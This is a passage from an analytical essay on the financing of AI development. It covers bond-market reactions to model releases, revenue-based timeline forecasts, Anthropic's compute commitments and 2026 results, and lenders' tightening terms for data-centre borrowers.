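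Bond prices do seem to react to news about AI, but Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Pricing Transformative AI* that US bond yields unexpectedly fell around the release of major models. The fall was typically more than a tenth of a percentage point (Andrews and Farboodi, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, 2025). They interpreted it as a sign that investors had come to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both.

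A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The yields stayed lower for weeks, and they fell mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. If faster progress meant only faster growth, yields should have risen. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds that yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, so the total effect may be smaller. These results suggest that investors take AI's effect on the economy seriously, but they do not show when investors expect transformative AI to arrive.

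If investors became convinced that transformative AI was close, the rise in interest rates would make AI projects more expensive to finance. The hypothetical $2 trillion system, which just breaks even at 12%, would lose money at higher rates unless its income grew along with the economy. GATE cannot show this effect because it does not model interest rates.

### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

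Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that growth in AI revenue was a better guide to timelines than impressions of how intelligent the models seemed. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he asked when AI would be able to do all remote work, meaning any job that a person can do from home. Such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scaled this up to an estimated $20 trillion worldwide, allowing for the smaller share of remote jobs in most other countries.

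He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that sum. Companies had spent about $100 billion on its chips in 2024, so revenue would have to grow 200-fold, or double between seven and eight times. At the average past rate of growth, this would take seven to eight years. But since early 2023, annualised revenue had been rising by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. If that continued, revenue would take about 250 years to reach the sum.

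Erdil considered both extremes unrealistic and preferred a path on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, reaching $20 trillion on this path would take more than 30 years. As evidence for a slowdown, he cited internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice more in the following 25 years.

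Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He based the estimate partly on a comparison with the human brain, because he expected AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaced. If chips kept improving at the current rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years data centres would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains together. He gave only about a 10% chance that software would suddenly speed up AI progress in the next decade without more chips.

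Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from other companies' investment in AI, not from what users pay for it, so Erdil was forecasting how much investment budgets would grow. His $20 trillion is close to what the planner in GATE spends worldwide in the first year to bring about automation. In Erdil's forecast, spending reaches that level only as automation becomes complete, because each round of investment depends on what AI has already earned.

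The wage bill may also be the wrong target for AI revenue. If competition pushed the price of AI labour down to a tenth of human wages, AI could do all the same work for $2 trillion a year. Revenue would need only 4.3 doublings to reach that, or a little over four years at one doubling a year. Lower prices would probably lead people to use more AI labour, so the true target may lie between $2 trillion and the full wage bill. Erdil might reply that revenue per chip had stayed at roughly $10,000 a year since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously, which suggests that revenue grows mainly because companies add more chips.

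So far, growth has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. The near doubling of capital expenditure by the five technology companies in 2026 is closer to his exponential path than to his preferred one, though one or two years of data are weak evidence about the next twenty.

### How capability raises the budget for more capability

Erdil and Epoch AI both assume that better AI brings in money for further development. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop more precisely. They mainly study recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, but in one version of their model, capability also raises output. That output can be the income of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. Part of it pays for more compute and data, which raise capability again.

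They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. For money that goes into training compute and data, the strength is

e(Y,C) × [e(C,T) + e(C,D)].

Here e(Y,C) is the effect of capability on output or the budget, and e(C,T) and e(C,D) are the effects of training compute and data on capability. A second loop also runs through money, which pays for the compute researchers use to run experiments and AI assistants. A third needs no extra money, because more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable. If the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating without outside help.

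Cunningham and colleagues could put rough numbers only on the loop through algorithms. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For this loop to sustain acceleration by itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated gain was about 9% a point, based on a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought this estimate was very likely too high, but that the effect was growing.

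A gain of 9% gives the loop through algorithms a strength of about 0.6, so the two loops through money would have to supply the remaining 0.4. By the same estimate of how compute affects capability, the budget, counting only money spent on training compute, would have to grow by about 7% for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over those 16 points, the budget would have had to grow nearly threefold, or almost sixfold if AI had made the engineers only twice as productive.

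AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so economic feedback loops could decide whether progress accelerates. But it isn't clear how much of that growth came from better models, since companies also gain customers through marketing or by adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the algorithmic one because new hardware takes time to build. They also warn that investment could eventually outgrow the economy that pays for it.

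AI developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as current sales. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know how the cost of raising money, through shares or debt, changes when a company's models improve. They also lack data on how the share of AI's value that developers capture changes over time. If that share falls as competitors catch up, AI could become much more useful without giving developers much more to spend.

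## 2026: why a developer that expects large profits still limits what it buys

Even with willing investors, a developer has to order compute before it knows what its customers will pay. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei gave even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. By this he means AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners that can do any digital work a person can. He gave it a 90% chance within ten years. Patel asked why, given these forecasts, Amodei was not buying as much compute as he could get.

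### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

Amodei described the business with invented round numbers. A developer spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion after its training cost. That same year, the developer spends $10 billion to train the next model. The old model provides $3 billion after running costs, so the company loses $7 billion that year.

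The model is an excellent investment on its own. At a discount rate of 12%, the $3 billion it brings in a year later is worth $2.68 billion today, against a cost of $1 billion. The company loses money because it pays for a large model with the income from a small one.

How fast training costs grow therefore decides whether such a company can pay its own way. Let T be the training cost of the current model and k the factor by which the cost rises for the next one. If every model earns three times its training cost after running costs, the company's surplus for the year is

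3T − kT = (3 − k)T.

If k is 10, the company needs $7 billion in outside funding, then $70 billion, then $700 billion. If k were 2.4, the annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, the company would have a surplus of $0.6 billion for each $1 billion it had spent on the current model. If k were 3.5, Epoch AI's more recent estimate, it would be $0.5 billion short for each $1 billion spent.

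The losses stop when training costs stop rising. If the $10 billion model brings in $40 billion and costs $10 billion to run, and its successor also costs $10 billion to train, the company makes $20 billion that year. Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually, because compute is growing threefold a year and he thinks even an economy transformed by AI would grow by only 10% to 20% a year.

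Until then, the company's fate depends on its newest and largest model. If the $10 billion model brought in no more than the $1 billion one had, the company would lose $7 billion on it, more than three times the profit from the earlier model. Investors have to pay for each model before it has any sales record.

Patel doubted that it made sense to treat each model as a separate business. He said a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins to competitors with better models. In Amodei's example, the model earns $250 million a month after running costs, so it repays half its training cost in two months and all of it in four.

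A major successor replaced OpenAI's GPT-5 in December 2025, about four months after its launch. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and had about $3 billion left after the cost of running its models. That covered about 60% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. The comparison is somewhat harsh because part of the research will also have helped later models, but it leaves out marketing and administration costs, which would increase the shortfall.

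Anthropic did better in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that its revenue was $16.3 billion and that it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left $13.9 billion. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure used to develop future models. But *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all of the company's compute and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Kahn's figure is higher even though it should cover only part of that spending, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

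Even at the higher figure, Anthropic's spending on developing its next models was about 70% of what its current models earned, compared with more than 300% for the developer in Amodei's example. That developer's training budget grows much faster than its sales, while in early 2026 Anthropic's sales were growing faster than its costs.

### Buying before the revenue arrives

Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and a yearly rate of nearly $10 billion by the end of 2025. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Amodei had to choose in early 2026 how much compute the company would have in late 2027.

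Suppose Amodei had trusted the trend and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year. Suppliers want a commitment of several years, and a five-year order would total $5 trillion, or 500 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at signing. Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

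The table shows how much the company would be short in the first year of the contract if revenue stayed at its end-of-2027 level all year and the company had no other costs.

| What happens to revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| It grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none |
| It falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| It grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
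| It grows tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei probably exaggerates the danger at $800 billion. A company that had multiplied its revenue 80-fold in two years could presumably raise $200 billion by selling shares.

The order could still be a good investment if revenue grows fivefold once more, to $1.25 trillion, and then stays there. The company would be $750 billion short in the first year and have $250 billion to spare in each of the next four. At a discount rate of 8%, the contract would have a net present value of $78 billion. But the company would first have to cover the $750 billion shortfall, which is about twice what the five largest American technology companies together spent on capital expenditure in 2025.

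If growth comes a year late and then stops at $1 trillion, the company never recovers the missing $900 billion. Better access to credit would only postpone that bankruptcy. The company also couldn't count on renting out its unused compute, because demand would probably be weak for its competitors too.

Anthropic therefore bought enough compute for what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for another year of tenfold growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he told a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. Amodei considered it a smaller risk to order too little and lose customers to competitors.

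### Patel's case for buying more

Patel said he would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Since the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, he thought Amodei, given his own forecast, should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest.

Amodei replied that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, and his own estimates support this. He expected the industry to build 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027, at a cost of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. Spread over five years, $10 trillion would pay for 130 to 200 gigawatts. Even the $1 trillion a year in his example of a purchase that would bankrupt Anthropic would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts. That is about two to three times what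 he expected the whole industry to build in 2027, so Anthropic could not have bought that much either.

He also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than spending $300 billion, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. The larger budget buys 3.3 times as much compute, an increase that takes about 13 months when compute triples every year. For the same reason, he saw little point in moving most of a company's compute from serving customers to research. If a company with $100 billion of compute raised research's share from 50% to 70%, it could train with only 1.4 times as much compute, and the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers.

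This is Amodei's weakest reply, because Altman starts from the same logarithmic relationship and still expects ever larger investments to pay. To reject that conclusion, Amodei would have to show that the next investment is worth less than it costs. Patel added that the extra compute matters a great deal if a competitor has it. Amodei conceded some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

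Amodei's main argument was that customers take time to adopt new technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years after the country of geniuses, or five at the very most. Start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before large companies, which have to get legal and security approval and then set it up for thousands of people. Medicine takes even longer. The Covid vaccine took about a year and a half to reach everyone after it was invented.

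Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the problem is that the models can't do the work. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee needs months to learn what an AI could read in minutes, and may be a bad hire. He may well be right, but it makes little difference to Anthropic's purchasing, because the company owes the same amount whether its customers are slow to adopt or its models are worse than it expected.

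Finally, Amodei argued that the industry was already on course to spend what Patel had in mind. If construction kept tripling, it would reach about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his prices, that would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year in 2029, so the "multiple trillions" he predicted for 2028 or 2029 fit 2029 better. If he meant only new construction in each year, data centres from earlier years would add to both totals.

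But this forecast assumes that somebody will pay for the construction. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI reports for a typical data centre, 300 gigawatts would cost $11.4 trillion up front. A single developer can also go bankrupt while the industry's total capacity keeps growing, so Amodei could believe the industry forecast and still refuse to order a large share of that capacity. The imaginary planner in GATE, who would invest $25 trillion at once, faces no risk of bankruptcy.

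### Anthropic's quarterly results

Anthropic had told investors that it expected to be profitable from 2028. Patel found this odd, because by then the company might have its "country of geniuses" and every reason to invest in a bigger one. Amodei answered that profit in this business depends mostly on errors in forecasting demand. A developer decides in advance how much compute to buy, customers then use part of it, and research gets the rest.

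In his example, the developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, and every $50 billion of compute used to serve customers brings in $150 billion. The other rows of the table use the same ratio.

| Revenue that customers bring | Compute that serves them | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | zero |
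| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |

A developer thus makes a large profit but has little compute for research if it underestimates demand, and loses money but has plenty of compute if it overestimates demand. By this account, a sound business can lose money, and a profitable one may have bought too little compute.

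Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. They appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October and later amendments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters, from which the first-quarter figures can be calculated. The last column draws on *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Zinner's 55% and Epoch AI's figure of almost $10 billion for compute in the third quarter.

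| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | about $2.10 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | about $1.70 |

According to Zinner, compute cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. The improvement since then fits Amodei's account well. Anthropic had committed to its capacity in advance, and revenue grew much faster than the cost of that capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 144%, and the company made an operating profit two years earlier than it had told investors to expect.

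The third quarter fits Amodei's example less well. Revenue grew by another 47%, but Anthropic had reserved too little compute and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. As a result, it made a loss, whereas in the example a developer that orders too little makes a larger profit. The example leaves out buying extra compute at short notice.

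Anthropic's operating loss would have disappeared if the same compute had cost 12% less under long-term contracts. It would also have disappeared without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, the company's profit margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

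Most headlines about the filing focused on a much bigger number, a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Nearly all of it came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company's value rises, the shares it owes these lenders become more valuable, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. This was also the main cause of the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion. The losses on the notes came from investors' growing optimism about Anthropic and took no money out of the company.

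Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion and that the company spent only $0.5 billion on equipment. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a figure of $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, which would mean that the company had used only about $10 billion in its history.

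### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The company's caution is less evident in its contracts. In *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, Collins (2026) quotes a phrase about investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". By Mowshowitz's count, the October filing listed roughly $800 billion in commitments. The total rose to $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, most of it for compute, with payments running until 2045.

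| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments on 2 November was conditional or could be cancelled. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

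Anthropic's customers have promised to pay much less than Anthropic itself has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave at little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, according to Kahn, just over 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company wrote in the filing. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as they had a year earlier, though price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter.

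It also has large reserves. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion, including an available credit line. In November, as Anthropic (2026) announced, it received $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public and $26.0 billion from selling them privately to seven companies, including its suppliers Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total is $264 billion before fees.

If revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would take in $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and owe $452 billion for its commitments. Its reserves would cover the $163 billion gap and leave $101 billion. Salaries and other costs would use up most of that, and the payments outside the total might use up the rest. The company could still last until about 2030 without growth, so its contracts fit Amodei's claim to plan for bad outcomes.

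The contracts are also far smaller than the $5 trillion order. The commitments for late 2027 to 2030 average $117 billion a year. In the interview, Patel guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028 and pay $100 billion a year for them, and Amodei called those numbers too small. Anthropic orders only a year or two ahead, so it can still add to its commitments, and Mowshowitz expects it will need more.

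Revenue has so far kept up with the tenfold yearly growth that Amodei did not dare to rely on. Starting from $10 billion, that growth would have brought it to a yearly rate of about $42 billion by mid-August 2026, and the actual rate for the third quarter was $68 billion. But growth of 47% a quarter amounts to only 4.7-fold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach about $560 billion a year at the end of 2027, and a company that had ordered $1 trillion a year would be $440 billion short. Amodei therefore had good reason to fear fivefold growth, even in a year when the business did better than he had planned for.

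OpenAI took on larger commitments relative to its income. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute up to 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't prove that OpenAI cancelled anything, but the later one is much closer to what Anthropic has signed for. Amodei had complained in the interview that some unnamed competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

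### Whether the caution is evidence for longer timelines

Patel thought Amodei's purchases suited someone who expected AI to generate trillions of dollars in about ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that the industry's revenue would not reach trillions before 2030. Whether his spending contradicts that forecast depends on how sure a developer must be of a date before it risks everything on it.

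Suppose a developer can order either $300 billion or $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. Once demand arrives, each dollar spent on compute brings in $1.50 of revenue. If demand arrives on time, the smaller order makes a total profit of $750 billion and the larger one $2.5 trillion. If demand is a year late, the developer takes in only $100 billion in the first year with either order. With the smaller order, it loses $200 billion that year and makes $600 billion over the next four. With the larger order, it is $900 billion short that year and goes bankrupt, leaving its shareholders with nothing.

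Shareholders who care only about those five years should prefer the larger order if the chance of demand arriving on time is above 19%. They can be reckless because their shares can't fall below zero in value, and lenders and suppliers bear the remaining losses. Stiglitz and Weiss describe similar behavior in borrowers, who choose risky projects when interest rates are high. If the shareholders also expect the company to be worth $1.5 trillion after the five years, provided it survives, they should prefer the larger order only if the chance is above 52%. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*).

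Demand will arrive on time only if developers build the technology by then and customers quickly start paying for it. If the technology has a 70% chance of being ready, and customers have a 60% chance of paying quickly once it exists, the combined chance is 42%, and the smaller order is better. Someone can therefore think that the country of geniuses will probably exist in two years and still refuse to order compute for it. Amodei's caution is good evidence that he is not close to certain when the revenue will come, but much weaker evidence of when he expects the technology.

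How much a company spends on AI also depends on whether it could survive disappointing revenue. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists the capital expenditure that larger companies planned for 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. All three have profitable businesses that would support them through a year or two of disappointing AI revenue, so they could outspend Anthropic even if they did not expect advanced AI any sooner. Anthropic has no other business to fall back on, and by late 2026 lenders were asking more of AI companies.

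Amodei's statements are also weaker evidence than Anthropic's contracts, because a chief executive who is about to sell shares has reasons to sound both prudent and optimistic. But the contracts are consistent with a wide range of timelines. Anthropic could meet its payments up to about 2030 from its reserves and its present level of sales, so a company that expected only steady growth in its existing business might have signed them too.

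A cautious developer could still delay AI by leaving itself too little compute for research. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic found $5.0 billion of compute to rent that it had not reserved in advance, because other companies had built spare capacity. A developer that orders too little can make up part of the shortfall later, at a higher price, as long as another company has taken the risk of building.

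## Autumn 2026: whether enough capital can be raised

Cloud companies had built the spare capacity that Anthropic rented, and by 2026 even the largest could no longer pay for their construction out of income. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips (capital expenditure) in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The paper projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' cash from operations for the first time.

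Some of these companies are much shorter of cash than others. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026) gives figures from the research firm GlobalData. Alphabet invested $132 billion while its operations brought in $127.1 billion. Amazon was $61.8 billion short and Oracle $5.4 billion. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over and Meta $13.8 billion, though both surpluses were smaller than a year earlier. The figures cover different lengths of time, so adding them up would be misleading.

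The companies plan to spend more in 2027. Ma (2026) puts the total at more than $1 trillion in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*. Morgan Stanley forecasts about $1.4 trillion for the same five companies and SpaceX, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Most analysts expect $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the big cloud companies' new computing capacity would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to provide more than half of that total, including about $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend investors' money without going through a bank. The $2.9 trillion estimate now looks too low, because capital expenditure in the first three years alone would come to between $2.2 trillion and $2.6 trillion.

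### The fall in borrowing after June

By Morgan Stanley's count, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. No AI borrower sold investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) in the United States in September.

The fall looks less severe against the rest of the year. June was the busiest month, and one earlier month had been even quieter than September. By the end of September companies had issued $466 billion, more than twice the $216 billion issued in all of 2025. Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and did not think capital was short. It noted that large companies had done much of their borrowing early. Data centre projects were also having trouble with permits, electricity and local politics, and a sharp rise in interest rates meant some developers might have to renegotiate their loans.

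Borrowing seems to have recovered since then. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported this estimate in late November. If it covers the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's estimate, companies borrowed about $133 billion in two months, nearly three times September's pace. A Federal Reserve measure with a different scope exceeds $680 billion.

Investors have enough money to provide these sums, since they lend the US government about $2 trillion a year to cover its deficit. AI companies are limited by how much investors will risk on one industry and which borrowers they will lend to.

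Fundraising results varied widely in the autumn. According to Ma, OpenAI cut the target for its latest share sale from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. Around the same time, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Meta said in a filing that it had enough capital for its current needs but thought it prudent to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If other companies also raise money early because they fear a shortage, they will make one more likely.

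### How lenders ration

Stiglitz and Weiss explained why a lender may refuse a borrower who offers a higher rate. A bank may also refuse an AI company because it limits how much it lends to any one industry, since a slump could make all those borrowers default together. Once the bank reaches that limit, a new borrower can't get a loan by offering a higher rate. In October, the head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its limit, Ma reports.

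Banks usually make room for new loans by selling old ones to other investors. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI債務市場急凍* that a loan of about $18 billion for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico was quoted in September at only 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Investors were worried about construction delays, the electricity supply and Oracle's growing debts. S&P, a rating agency, had cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating in July. At 90 cents, selling the whole loan would cost the banks $1.8 billion, but keeping it would leave them less room to lend to the next project.

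Ratings also limit who can lend. Many insurance companies can buy only investment-grade debt, so a company with a lower rating can't borrow from them at any interest rate.

CoreWeave rents AI chips to developers and cloud companies. In June it sold bonds at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports. The average yield for all borrowers below investment grade was 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), so most of the increase came from worries about CoreWeave and companies like it.

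By late November another CoreWeave bond yielded 18%. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on the same day banks were preparing to lend the company $4.5 billion at 7% to 7.5%, though they had not yet set the final price. The loan would pay for chips that CoreWeave had agreed to run for Meta. Meta does not owe the debt, but its payments under the contract would cover it, and the lenders could seize the chips if CoreWeave defaulted. Because of this backing, bankers expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating, although CoreWeave itself does not have one.

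### Why both interest rates can be right

In November the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years, or about 21% a year. If owners of ordinary bonds would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, their expected loss is 60% of 21%, or about 13% a year. Subtracting that from the 18% yield leaves about 5%, roughly what ten-year US government bonds were paying.

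If the owner of the Meta-backed loan would recover 90 cents on the dollar in a default, the expected loss is about 2% a year, so an interest rate of 7% also leaves about 5% after losses. These recovery rates are guesses, and the chance of default implied by insurance prices is too high because sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. But lenders who see the same chance of CoreWeave defaulting could still reasonably demand 7% on the Meta-backed loan and 18% on the other.

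The difference can turn a data centre owner's profit into a loss. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Suppose the campus earns 10% of that each year, or $4.1 billion, after running costs and wear, and the owner has borrowed three quarters of the cost.

| Interest rate | Interest per year | Left for the owner | Return on the owner's own $10.25 billion |
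|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.2 billion | $1.9 billion | 19% |
| 10% | $3.1 billion | $1.0 billion | 10% |
| 15% | $4.6 billion | −$0.5 billion | −5% |
| 18% | $5.5 billion | −$1.4 billion | −14% |

The owner loses money at any interest rate above 13.3%. A building can therefore be worth constructing if the tenant is Meta but not if the tenant is a start-up paying the same rent. CoreWeave's average interest rate was still only 7.9% at the end of September. But it had invested $14.5 billion in three months, and it can keep up that pace only if it keeps finding customers whom lenders trust.

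OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his first draft in March 2026. He argued that they could not support large construction loans on their own, so they rented capacity from bigger companies and in effect relied on those companies' good credit.

SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has tried to build for OpenAI more directly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that it has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion of capital to fulfil them. By October it had not completed a single data centre, and its plan to go public was on hold. The contracts may well be worth more than they cost, but their value depends on whether OpenAI can pay for many years.

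Companies with excellent credit sometimes pay extra to avoid taking on debt themselves. Meta, for example, financed most of its $30 billion Hyperion data centre through outside investors. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the interest rate was at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own debt, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the deal.

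### Whether AI will pay too late or never

The tighter lending has two common explanations. One is that lenders doubt AI will ever earn back what companies are spending on it. The other, which Parekh prefers, is that AI works but its revenue will take longer to arrive than borrowers had assumed.

Estimates of future revenue fit either explanation. Gartner, a market research firm, calculated that spending on data centres will pay off only if their owners take in a total of $8.5 trillion by the end of the decade, but it expects AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion by then. If $1.2 trillion of that came in the final year and revenue then doubled every year, the total would pass $8.5 trillion about a year and a half later. With 20% annual growth it would take about three years, and with no growth about four.

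A delay of three or four years in revenue matters more for AI than it did for railways, whose tracks lasted for decades. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and they become obsolete within a few years. By the time customers were paying enough, only the buildings and power supply would still be useful, and the owner would need to buy new chips. Lenders who financed the first chips can therefore lose as much as if the revenue had never come.

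CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so it could profit from every current contract and still fail when those contracts end.

Share sales are some evidence of which explanation is closer to the truth, because companies do not have to repay shareholders by a set date. Investors who expect AI to pay off late would avoid AI companies' bonds but still buy their shares. Anthropic's large fundraising in November fits this pattern, but OpenAI's difficulties do not, and neither does the fall in technology shares in late October, when companies announced they would keep spending heavily. The Meta-backed loan is poor evidence for either explanation, since Meta must pay CoreWeave even if it makes no money from AI.

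Lenders lent more for AI in 2026 than ever before, and Bank of America's analysts thought that investment-grade companies could still borrow as much as they needed. But lenders had become much more particular about who would repay them and when.

Van Nieuwerburgh is more pessimistic about the industry as a whole. He estimates that AI infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years for investors to earn a 10% return. He expects companies to build too much, as happens in every property boom, after which "the prices will collapse". The $3.7 trillion is about 7% of the $50 trillion that employers worldwide pay in wages, so AI companies could earn it by automating a modest share of human work, but only if they charged close to human wages, which competition makes unlikely.

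### Railways, telecoms and electrification

The $3.7 trillion would have to support an enormous amount of construction. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, investment in American AI infrastructure totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and another 117 gigawatts later, but never finish a further 227 gigawatts that they planned.

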